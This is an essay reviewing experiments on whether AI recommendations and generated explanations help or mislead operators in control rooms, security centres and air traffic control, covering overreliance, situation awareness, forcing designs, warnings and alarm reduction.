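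Ranking the alarms by priority did appear to help in the alarm flood, and it needs neither AI nor extra text. The evidence for this is only moderate, because the researchers ran about 30 tests for each comparison, and one or two would probably fall below p = .05 by chance. The AI's effect on speed in the simpler scenarios is much too strong to be explained by chance.

The AI may have failed to help in the flood partly because its first recommendation didn't work. It advised participants to control the cooling water by hand, but the manual control had failed too. It advised them to call a supervisor only afterward.

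### Faster, but less aware

In a related comparison on the same three scenarios, 23 people worked without the AI and 25 worked with it. The researchers measured situation awareness with SART after each scenario and with a version of SPAM during it. For SPAM, they asked three questions, usually in the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, and scored each answer from 1 to 5.

People with the AI scored significantly lower on SPAM than people without it. The two groups' SART ratings did not differ significantly, so people with the AI felt about as aware as the others. Total workload on the NASA-TLX was also about the same, although people with the AI were less frustrated.

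The lower scores with AI guidance are weaker evidence of reduced awareness than they seem, because the two groups did not always answer the same questions. To test perception, Amazu and colleagues asked people without the AI which of two alarms needed attention first, and why, but could instead ask people with the AI "What is the AI decision support system about?" The question on understanding changed similarly, from the cause of an alarm to the content of the AI's suggestion. The lower scores could therefore come partly from comparing awareness of the plant with awareness of the AI. The scorers could also tell from the answers who had used the AI.

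The third question avoids the first of these problems. After participants had acted, the researchers asked everyone what would now change in the plant and why. People with the AI scored significantly lower on this question too, and different wording can't explain the gap. This is the experiment's best evidence that people who followed the AI's instructions knew less about what their own actions would do.

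This is probably because a short list of steps spares the operator some thinking. Someone who works through a full procedure has to identify the fault, act and check the result, and may learn how the process behaves along the way. A generated explanation could restore some of that understanding by describing what should happen after each step. None of these experiments tested this, and an operator in a hurry could still skip the text and carry out the steps.

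Observations from the sessions also suggest that people used the guidance in very different ways. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at first, and some skipped crucial steps in it. Many preferred the ordinary screen procedures. Others turned to the AI mainly when they realised they had too little time for the full procedure. People who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI.

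In the third scenario, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm. None of them focused on it alone, because other alarms kept drawing their attention. A written explanation that names the most important alarm might work no better than the supervisor's instruction, unless the display also makes the other alarms less prominent.

### Does awareness lead to correct action?

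Researchers can't judge an explanation by its effect on situation awareness alone, because better awareness doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. Endsley found that SAGAT and SPAM, two measures of situation awareness, predicted performance equally well. Her figures imply an average correlation of about 0.46 between awareness scores and performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

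Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object to how Endsley selected results. Many papers reported several correlations between situation awareness and performance, but Endsley averaged only those that were statistically significant or nearly so. She also gave a paper the full score for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was significant. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the average correlation fell to 0.29.

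They also worked out how easily a paper could earn the full score. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, each test has a 41% chance of reaching significance. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79.

A paper with ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of receiving the full score even if awareness were unrelated to performance.

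Endsley left out some results because not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. That is reasonable. Knowing the level in a distant tank won't help an operator choose between a blocked strainer and a closing valve, and including questions about it would make awareness seem less useful than it is. But a researcher has to decide which questions are relevant before seeing which ones predict performance. For the coolant alarm, the pressure drop across the strainer would be an obvious thing to ask about.

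In a larger meta-analysis, *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (2022), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues combined 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers and found an average of 0.26. If both are normally distributed, a person with above-average awareness would have about a 58% chance of above-average performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness may matter a lot in some tasks and hardly at all in others. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which draws on 87 studies, also reports a moderate positive association with performance.

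These are correlations, so they don't establish that raising awareness would improve performance by even this much. Workload could affect both awareness and performance. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in a task with uncrewed inspection vehicles. An explanation that adds reading during an alarm flood could therefore lower awareness of everything it leaves out, even if it improves understanding of the fault it covers.

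Operators' own sense of their awareness is an even weaker guide. In the chemical-plant experiment, the SART ratings did not reflect the lower SPAM scores, and many Sasol operators believed they were doing well when they had missed alarms. This also limits newer tools that estimate awareness automatically. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, trained a neural network to predict the SART scores of nuclear operators from factors such as training and stress, with an average error of 13.8%. Such a system may be good at predicting how aware operators feel without detecting what they have missed, which matters more in a control room.

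Measured awareness, felt awareness and correct action therefore don't reliably improve together. In the simpler chemical-plant scenarios, people with the AI acted faster and felt about as aware as people without it, but knew less about what would happen next. Their lower awareness did little visible harm because the AI led them to a remedy that worked. Operators need that knowledge most when the advice is wrong, which the experiment was not designed to test.

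## Do the findings hold for trained operators?

Most of the people who followed wrong advice in these experiments were students or online workers doing a task they had only just learned. Operators have advantages over them because they know the plant, follow written procedures, can consult colleagues and have to answer for their decisions. An operator who has cleared many blocked strainers may notice at once that an explanation doesn't mention the pressure drop across the strainer. But experience could also make a familiar-sounding diagnosis easier to accept, and a colleague who looks at the same faulty reading may make the same mistake.

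Few experiments can show whether the findings hold for trained operators. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, and 12 used people with no expertise in that work. Only four used people with relevant experience: nuclear operators in one, airline pilots in one and car drivers in two.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has studied whether novices can stand in for operators. It ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The NRC reports that the simulator results validated the earlier findings. That supports using novices to study routine tasks, but rejecting a plausible wrong diagnosis takes knowledge of the plant that novices don't have. Even in simple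 alarm handling, the working operators in the LSU studies matched students at a low alarm rate but were about twice as fast at a higher one.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The best evidence on trained operators comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators. None of the experiments used machine-generated text, but some crews received reasons in words.

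The first two experiments were about automation that runs individual parts of a plant. For example, a controller keeps a temperature or pressure at its set value, an interlock blocks an unsafe action, and an automatic program switches a group of components on or off in a fixed order. With conventional displays, operators may have to infer what this automation has done from its effects on the plant. The more transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the affected component and gave controllers and programs their own screens. Crews also received verbal messages about what the automation was doing.

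In the third experiment, the automation ran the whole plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and the crew stepped in when something failed. Extra displays showed the current step, any alerts, and past and upcoming actions. Crews without these displays had to work out the plant's state from the process readings.

| | Automation of single components (experiments 1 and 2) | Automation of the whole plant (experiment 3) |
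| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to upsets | Faster with transparency | No clear benefit |
| Abnormal readings detected | More | Fewer |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Higher in experiment 2 only | No difference |

The second experiment is the most relevant to written explanations. Some crews received messages that named the failed equipment and gave the reason for the failure, such as "Feed pump stopped because its oil pressure fell" (an invented example). Others received messages without the reason, or no messages. Crews who received the reasons rated their own situation awareness higher on the SART questionnaire, so the result shows only that they felt better informed.

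These messages also had an advantage over a language model's diagnosis, because a protection system that stops a pump can report the rule it applied. A generated explanation of an alarm is usually an inference about a fault that no instrument has measured directly, so it can be wrong even when the software works as designed.

In the third experiment, crews of licensed operators with the extra displays detected fewer abnormal readings and checked system information less often. The additional information about the automation seems to have drawn their attention away from the plant. In a later report, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020), Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe cite this experiment as a demonstration that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

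The experiments differed in several ways, and it is hard to tell which difference mattered. The first two showed some of the information beside the components that operators were already watching, while the third showed it on separate screens. The crews had also never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. The third experiment varied staffing, overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios as well as transparency. An explanation in its own window would be more like the third design than the first two, but that similarity can only suggest a risk.

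Skraaning and colleagues also describe a case in which designers gave experts too little information. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. The transition training and the crew's operations manual did not mention the software, and the cockpit did not show when it was active. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and trained pilots fought automation they could not understand. A short message explaining the nose-down command might have directed them to the sensor.

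Laboratory findings do not always carry over to settings like these, and operators can do better than those findings predict. A common prediction is that heavier automation improves routine work but leaves people less aware and less able to take over when it fails. In a 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four simulator studies and did not find this pattern. In the third transparency experiment, for instance, they identified 17 probable cases of crews losing track of the plant, reviewed them with experts and concluded that the predicted loss of performance was absent. But they acknowledge that realistic scenarios vary widely, which can hide real effects.

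The three experiments do not measure overreliance, because the automation acted on the plant and reported what it did. The crews received no recommendation that they could accept or reject.

### Security alerts and four kinds of explanation

Analysts in a security operations centre make that kind of decision all day when they triage alerts, deciding which ones are real attacks. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Rajhans works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks.

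Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false alarms, with four alerts for each of four explanation styles. One style showed only the AI's confidence, as bars and colours. Another gave two or three generated sentences that went from an observation to a conclusion. The counterfactual style described what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would have had lower priority if the traffic had not come from an address on a list of known threats. This style sometimes included sliders for trying other values. The hybrid style showed the confidence bar and let participants open a written explanation underneath.

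| | Confidence | Generated text | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Changed their first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants were fastest with the generated text, which was only two or three sentences long. With counterfactual explanations, they took 4.5 seconds longer per alert and had the highest workload, but made more correct decisions. This fits the view that explanations help when they give people something to test. The hybrid style did best. It contained the same kind of text as the text-only style, but participants could leave it closed when an alert looked simple.

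These differences are less certain than they look. The 24 participants made 96 decisions with each style, so the gap between text and counterfactuals is about seven decisions. Rajhans reports an F statistic of 18.4 for accuracy, which compares the differences between styles with the random scatter around them. If the alerts were about equally hard, four alerts per person would normally produce enough scatter to lower that figure to about 3. The scatter could be smaller if nearly everyone got the same alerts right and the same ones wrong, but then the result would depend heavily on which alerts were paired with which style, and the paper does not report this.

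Rajhans also reports that novices tended to trust the generated text too much. Participants read the text quickly and sometimes accepted it without question, and their trust ratings varied more than with the other styles. Several practitioners, however, hesitated to trust unstructured prose. This is some evidence that expertise protects against overtrust, but the paper does not report accuracy separately for analysts and students, or for right and wrong recommendations. Its "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a high score does not show that people trusted the AI only when it was right.

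The experiment also had no group that saw a recommendation without an explanation, so its results can suggest which style of explanation works better, but not whether a two-sentence generated explanation is better than none.

### Choosing which evidence to show

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, built an assistant that selects evidence for a security analyst instead of recommending an answer. An alert can come with dozens of measurements of network traffic, such as packet counts and the contents of messages. The assistant learned from past investigations which groups of measurements were worth examining for a given alert. Simulated analysts carried out those investigations, because the researchers lacked labelled data from real ones.

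The user study had 13 participants, only one of whom had experience with intrusion-detection systems. They classified four alerts under each of three conditions. In the "analyst-only" baseline, they saw all the measurements. With one-time assistance, they saw only the measurements the assistant selected. With iterative assistance, they could switch between the selection and the full set.

| | All measurements | Assistant's selection | Selection, with access to everything |
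| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |

The assistant's selection made participants faster and more accurate. They made 45 correct decisions out of 52 with it and 34 without it (p = .008). Seven of the 11 extra correct decisions came from one difficult kind of alert, a false alarm that nobody recognised when all the measurements were on the screen. With the selection, participants also beat the assistant working alone, which was right about 75% of the alerts.

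The baseline differed somewhat from working without AI, because participants seem to have had charts of Shapley values in both conditions. They rated their use of the explanations at 4.1 out of 5 in the baseline, about the same as with the selection (4.2). If they did have the charts in both, they did better with the selection because they had less to look at, rather than because they had an explanation.

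All the benefit disappeared when participants could return to the full set. Singh and colleagues suggest that people without expertise found it hard to reconcile the two views, and an experienced analyst might manage better. But this condition always came last, and everyone saw the same four alerts in it, so tiredness or harder alerts could also explain the drop. The study is evidence that novices benefit from a good selection of evidence when they work at an unhurried two or three minutes per alert, but it contains almost no evidence about security analysts.

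Other researchers have had similar trouble testing professionals. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a controlled study with 15 practitioners and 25 students standing in for analysts, but leaves it for future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

### Right decisions without the right reasons

Experts can check an explanation only against knowledge they can recall, and they may not always be able to say why an alarm is real. The 2026 field study *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* tested this by asking 12 employees of a working security centre whether real alarms from that centre were true security problems, and why. They decided correctly in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause.

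If the analysts explained every decision, at least 44 out of 100 decisions were correct but lacked the correct reason. In those cases, the analysts may have recognised a pattern from experience, known which alarms in their network are usually false, or guessed correctly. The study did not test an AI aid, so it supports two different predictions about one. A good explanation could supply the cause that analysts often miss. But an analyst who doesn't know the cause would also have trouble noticing that a generated explanation has it wrong, particularly if the recommended decision seems right.

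Records from working security centres suggest that analysts mostly use language models to understand evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Singh and others, who examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts made over ten months. The analysts mainly asked for help making sense of events, interpreting low-level technical data and improving their writing, and made the decisions themselves. Each analyst asked an average of about seven questions a month.

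An analyst who chooses when to ask has already decided that the text is worth reading, unlike an operator who gets a paragraph with every alarm. Choosing when to ask may reduce the time spent reading, but it does not show that analysts noticed wrong answers. An analyst can make the final decision and still base it on a mistaken interpretation of the data.

The quality of the text matters for trained operators too. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* also cites a study by Kramer and others with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. When analysts worked on the summaries with the model, they spent less effort and produced more readable and consistent summaries.

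Practitioners don't assume that experience protects them from relying too much on language models. Thurner, Jost and Horstmann (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who worked in security centres and had used these models. The interviewees blamed the tools' limits less on the models than on poorly prepared organisations and human factors that lead to over-reliance. They were still very willing to adopt the tools, partly because competition left them few alternatives. Interviews can show what practitioners worry about, but they can't measure how often practitioners follow wrong advice.

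### Brain activity in air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers have less time to read than most security analysts. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2025), Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues tested visual explanations on 11 experienced controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. The experienced controllers were mostly instructors and averaged 15 years in the job.

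Participants worked with an algorithm that proposed course changes to keep aircraft apart. In the "BlackBox" condition, they saw the proposed routes, the orders to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. In the "HeatMap" condition, they also saw green areas into which each aircraft could safely turn and red areas where a turn would bring it too close to another. A controller could use the map to judge why the algorithm had proposed a left turn and whether a right turn would have been safe.

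Cartocci and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and calculated

workload index = theta activity at the front of the head ÷ alpha activity further back.

Theta and alpha are slow rhythms in brain activity. Theta tends to rise with mental effort and alpha tends to fall, so a harder task should give a higher score.

| Measure | HeatMap compared with BlackBox | Experts compared with students |
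| --- | --- | --- |
| Workload from brain activity | Lower (p = .034) | No significant difference |
| Acceptance from brain activity | Higher, but not significantly (p = .07) | No significant difference |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher (p = .048) | Lower (p = .002) |
| Expected effect on work performance | No significant difference | Lower (p < .001) |

The heat map reduced the workload index about equally for experts and students. The display accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in the index, although most of the rest came from differences between people. The analysis used recordings from only one scenario per display. Lower effort could be good, if a controller understood the proposal more easily, or bad, if the controller had stopped thinking about alternatives.

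Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such displays could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but they don't report any measure of accuracy or what happened when the algorithm's proposal was bad.

The interviews are less favourable to explanations than the questionnaires. Experts ultimately preferred the simpler display. They worried that the heat map would clutter the screen, hide important information and hold their attention for too long. They also considered detailed explanations more useful in training and planning than in live traffic. When the algorithm's proposal differed from their own, some controllers began to doubt their own solutions, and this affected students more. So experience may help people keep to their own judgement, which protects them when the algorithm is wrong but also makes them miss good advice when it is right.

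The experiment used visual explanations, not written ones. Cartocci and colleagues chose this format partly because, according to earlier research, text can monopolise attention and disrupt awareness in fast-moving work. They recommend that future studies compare text, graphics and mixtures of the two.

### A language-model assistant for a reactor testbed

Developers are also building language-model assistants for reactor operators. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant based on GPT-4o that answers questions about a small experimental facility. Pumps move fluid around three connected loops, and electric heaters replace nuclear fuel. The assistant receives current readings along with forecasts from a digital twin, a computer model of the facility, and replies in ordinary language.

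Lim and colleagues conclude that the interface "reduces cognitive load" and can improve operators' decisions, but they did not measure any operator's workload, speed or accuracy. Their main evidence is a single question and the assistant's reply. They also report that the assistant flagged impossible readings they fed it, such as a negative flow rate.

The published exchange gives reasons for doubt. The facility was idle, with its control rod fully inserted and its heaters producing no power. The input contained those readings and a forecast of conditions after an increase in power. The reply used the forecast as the standard for the current readings, describing the power as "significantly lower than expected" and the low temperatures as signs of insufficient heat generation, although an idle facility should be cold. An expert would probably see the mistake, but might first spend time looking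 for a fault that didn't exist.

The reply is also about 400 words long, which would take an average reader about 100 seconds. Lim and colleagues praise the assistant for specific guidance, such as moving the control rod in steps of 5% and waiting 30 seconds after each one, but the printed reply only recommends adjusting the rod gradually. A current model would probably answer this question better, but a better reply would not show that operators find the plant easier to run with it.

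### How far expertise protects people

Expertise probably helps operators reject some wrong advice, but nobody has shown that it reliably keeps fluent explanations from misleading them. The table compares how well the main experiments with trained or partly trained participants could have tested this.

| Study | Participants | Pace | How often the advice was wrong | Separate results for wrong advice |
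| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skraaning and Jamieson | Licensed nuclear crews | Realistic simulator | No recommendations to accept or reject | None |
| Rajhans | 12 analysts, 12 students | 17 to 21 seconds per alert | Not reported | None |
| Singh and colleagues | 13 people, nearly all novices | Two to three minutes per alert | Assistant wrong on about a quarter of alerts, but made no recommendation | Accuracy by type of alert |
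| Cartocci and colleagues | 11 experienced controllers, 10 students | Simulated traffic | Not reported | None |

Only Rajhans tested generated text with working professionals, and that experiment does not show how often they followed a wrong recommendation. Some of the pathologists who estimated tumour cells changed a correct assessment to an incorrect one after seeing wrong advice, so professional knowledge does not fully protect against it.

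One reason is that an operator has to check a recommendation before knowledge of the plant can expose an error. As a simple model,

share of wrong advice rejected = share of recommendations checked × share of errors that a check reveals.

Training should mainly raise the second number. The figures below are invented.

| | Recommendations checked | Errors that a check reveals | Wrong advice rejected |
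| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Expert | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Expert who has come to trust the aid | 30% | 90% | 27% |

In this model, an expert who checks half as often as a novice loses the whole advantage over the novice. The model is crude, since an expert may recognise an absurd diagnosis without opening another display. But the concern is realistic, because licensed crews in the third nuclear experiment verified less when they had more information about the automation. Operators who have used a reliable aid for years have also had far more time to lose the habit of checking than participants in a two-hour study.

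Procedures and colleagues could keep the rate of checking high. A procedure can require an operator to confirm the pressure drop before switching strainers, whatever the explanation recommends, and a second person may object to a diagnosis that the first has accepted. These safeguards work best when they draw on different evidence, because a second person who reads the same explanation and sees the same false valve position does not provide an independent check.

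Researchers would need many wrong recommendations to measure the protection directly, and a good aid produces few. If an aid is wrong 5% of the time, 12 operators who each handle 20 alarms will see 12 wrong recommendations in total, so a single decision will change the measured overreliance rate by about eight percentage points. Raising the error rate to 25% would provide 60 wrong recommendations, but operators would soon learn that the aid was poor and check it more often than a good one.

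## Can design and timing prevent the harm?

Experts can't find a mistake in a diagnosis they never check, so most proposed remedies are meant to make people check, by delaying the advice, attaching warnings to it or telling people they trust it too much. Other remedies are meant to free up the operator's time. In the Sasol floods, an alarm arrived every 5.5 seconds on average, so a remedy that added six seconds to every alarm would take more time than the operator had.

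### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors interrupt snap judgements with checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 online participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and supported its suggestions with estimates of carbohydrates saved and similarity of flavour.

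In the forcing designs, participants either answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to see it. In the comparison designs, the advice and reasons appeared immediately. The study did not include operators, machine-written prose or a deadline.

| Result for picking the ingredient | Advice at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
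| Correct, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by a quarter but did not change overall accuracy. Based on the averages, accuracy on questions where the AI was right appears to have fallen from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain from reduced overreliance. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait. In the average Sasol flood, five or six more alarms would arrive during a 30-second wait.

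Buçinca and colleagues also found that, on the full task, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, but both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a less encouraging experiment with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

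The best evidence for having people answer before they see generated text comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Trainee teachers in China read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. GPT-4 drafted recommendations, which Yan edited so that half were right and half contained one plausible error. When the advice was misleading, trainees who answered first chose both the right plan and the right reason in 53.5% of cases, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. Trainees who answered first copied the misleading advice completely in 26% of cases, compared with 47% for the others.

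When the advice was right, the trainees who answered first scored 65.2% and the others 66.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. If that difference is taken at face value, answering first would do more harm than good only if the aid were right more than about 94% of the time. But the confidence interval also includes a loss of about 12 points when the advice is right, which would lower that threshold to about 57%. Yan excluded anyone who finished the 12 scenarios in under eight minutes, an average of 40 seconds each, so the result applies to people with time to read.

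A less demanding version shows advice only when the person and the AI disagree. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested it in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) with 86 online participants who compared photographs of faces. The AI was right in 92.5% of cases and gave no reasons.

| Errors per 100 decisions | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
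| AI right, person wrong | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| AI wrong, person agreed with it | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Total | 7.7 | 6.8 |

The totals did not differ significantly. If the differences are real, this design is worse wherever agreeing with a wrong AI does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as contradicting a correct one. In 1.9 of every 100 decisions, the participant independently made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared and nothing prompted the participant to reconsider.

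Kokje and colleagues let another 80 participants request advice. They requested it in 27% of cases, which saved some reading, but they were no more accurate overall than when the advice was always visible. The vehicle experiments had similar results.

None of these studies reports how many seconds answering first adds, but in the alien-medicine experiment it added 14 seconds per puzzle under time pressure. An operator might have 14 seconds to spare once per fault, but not for every alarm.

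Users may also be less willing to accept a system that interrupts them. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the researcher Riva suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate such interruptions, while users of everyday software tend to abandon systems that impose them.

### Warnings and highlighted uncertainty

Reading a warning takes less time than giving a first answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three changes to advice from GPT-4o. One added a sentence telling readers to verify the information. Another highlighted uncertain words in red or pink. The last removed the stated answer, so readers had to work it out from the argument. The 400 online participants each answered two law-school logic questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars, first alone and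 then with advice. They had no time limit.

The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (p = .04), and it had no such effect in the jar task. Bo and colleagues ran 36 such comparisons, so one result near that level could well be luck. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That is an odd reading, because the disclaimer did change behaviour in one of the two tasks.

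Highlighting made people more sceptical of all the advice. It would lower accuracy once the AI was right in more than about 56% of disagreements, even if everyone who rejected wrong advice then found the right answer. The colours also showed the probability the model had assigned to each word, not the chance that the diagnosis was right. A language model could give a high probability to every word of "blocked strainer" when the actual fault was a stuck valve.

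The disclaimer was 22 words long and would take an average reader about 5.5 seconds to read, which is the whole interval between alarms in the Sasol floods. Operators would soon stop reading it, and Bo and colleagues expect a fixed warning to lose its effect with repetition. Leaving the answer implicit would be a poor choice for a control room, because in the jar task it nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt.

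Trainers could instead give the warning once, before a shift. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified invented tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Participants told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its mistakes than those told it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about AI errors also helped people avoid picking up the AI's bias and repeating it when they later worked alone.

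The warning reduced the harm from a bad AI aid, but in the last experiment, people who had both still made more errors than people who had no AI. The samples were easy to classify unaided, so the task was a poor case for using an AI.

### Telling people that their trust is misplaced

Software could also track how an operator uses an aid and step in when the operator trusts it too much or too little. The University of Western Australia tried this with prompts to slow down and check the display. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* reports that the prompts had no effect on accuracy and did not add to the benefit of a more transparent display.

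One likely reason is that such a message doesn't tell people where to look. A ten-word prompt takes under three seconds to read, but the operator also needs time to do the check, and during an alarm flood may not know which of several displays to look at.

Telling people whether each answer was right doesn't solve the problem either. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 1,372 people across three experiments solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. They had an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to give correct or faulty answers. Faulty answers lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points in the first experiment. In the third, payment and feedback for each puzzle changed how well people did, but faulty answers still lowered accuracy. Operators would get weaker feedback, because they may not learn for hours whether a diagnosis was right.

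### Showing less when the operator is busy

If operators lack time to check everything, software could show them less. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for US Navy submarines. A sailor on watch would monitor cybersecurity alerts from nearly a thousand computers and other devices while also tracking nearby vessels. An AI would investigate the alerts and write out its reasoning for the sailor to review.

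The system would estimate the sailor's load from data the submarine already records, without sensors on the body. A torpedo in the water, a man overboard, periscope depth, more than 15 tracked vessels or three manoeuvres in an hour would each count as high load. The system would separately estimate exposure to attack, which rises when the submarine communicates with the outside world.

For each alert, the software would then choose one of four actions:

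- handle the alert itself and keep a record
- show the sailor the single riskiest step in the AI's reasoning
- ask the sailor to review all the reasoning
- send the alert to specialists on shore, if communications allow

As load rises, the proposed system would show the sailor fewer alerts, each giving a single step. It would interrupt more readily when exposure is high. The proposal includes no reading times, but a 25-word step takes about six seconds to read at average speed.

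Nobody has tested the system. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that the ship's data can predict how well people review AI reasoning, a "hypothesis rather than a result", and say the thresholds need calibrating. They also worry that letting the system handle more alerts when the workload is high could train the sailor to rubber-stamp its decisions, particularly since people juggling tasks are already prone to complacency. They would keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly make the sailor review some alerts that the AI could have handled.

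Deciding when to show explanations would be harder in a refinery than on a submarine. A submarine crew evading a torpedo has a heavy workload, but the risk of hacking is low if the submarine has no outside connection. In a refinery, the fault that most needs explaining is often the one causing the flood of alarms. A system that withheld text whenever alarms came quickly would have withheld it at Milford Haven. Shortening the text to one instrument reading and one action would be safer than withholding it.

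### Cutting alarms at the source

Engineers can also remove needless alarms before anyone has to read explanations of them. Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (August 2026) describes how Rompetrol Rafinare used software from the automation vendor Emerson to reduce nuisance alarms and bring its refinery into line with EEMUA 191. The 95% figure comes from Emerson and measures the drop in alarms, so it doesn't show how quickly operators find faults.

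A cut of that size would turn the 110 alarms of an average Sasol flood into five or six, one every 109 seconds. An operator could then read a 200-word explanation of each and have nearly a minute left before the next. This calculation is optimistic, because a plant can remove most of its alarms by fixing a few faulty instruments that chatter all day and still have a flood when a compressor fails. Engineers reduce the alarms in advance, so the work takes none of the operator's time during an upset.

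Operators with fewer alarms still have to diagnose the fault, though. In the ethylene simulation, removing nearly all the alarms did not clearly help operators find the open valve sooner. Alarm reduction can therefore replace explanations that only restate obvious or trivial alarms, but it complements explanations of a fault that is still puzzling when five alarms are left. In that case, reduction should come first because it gives operators time to read.

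Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones* reported in November 2026 that one team in a British water project is working on an AI tool to help controllers identify root causes, while another is writing alarm-management guidelines based on oil and gas standards. The project began in July and has finished the tool's designs, so it has no results from control rooms yet.

### What the standards and the AI Act require

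ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 require a plant to establish, for each alarm, what the operator should do and what will happen if the operator does nothing. They also encourage plants to give operators this information in a written response procedure. Neither standard requires machine-written explanations or sets a minimum accuracy or maximum reading time for them. But an explanation that recommends something other than the documented response would bypass the review that the standards are meant to ensure, so a plant should not let explanations advise anything beyond that response.

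Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee AI systems the Act classes as high-risk be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article does not require a written explanation with each output, so a provider could comply through good training and a clear display. A fluent explanation that operators can't check would do little to meet these requirements.

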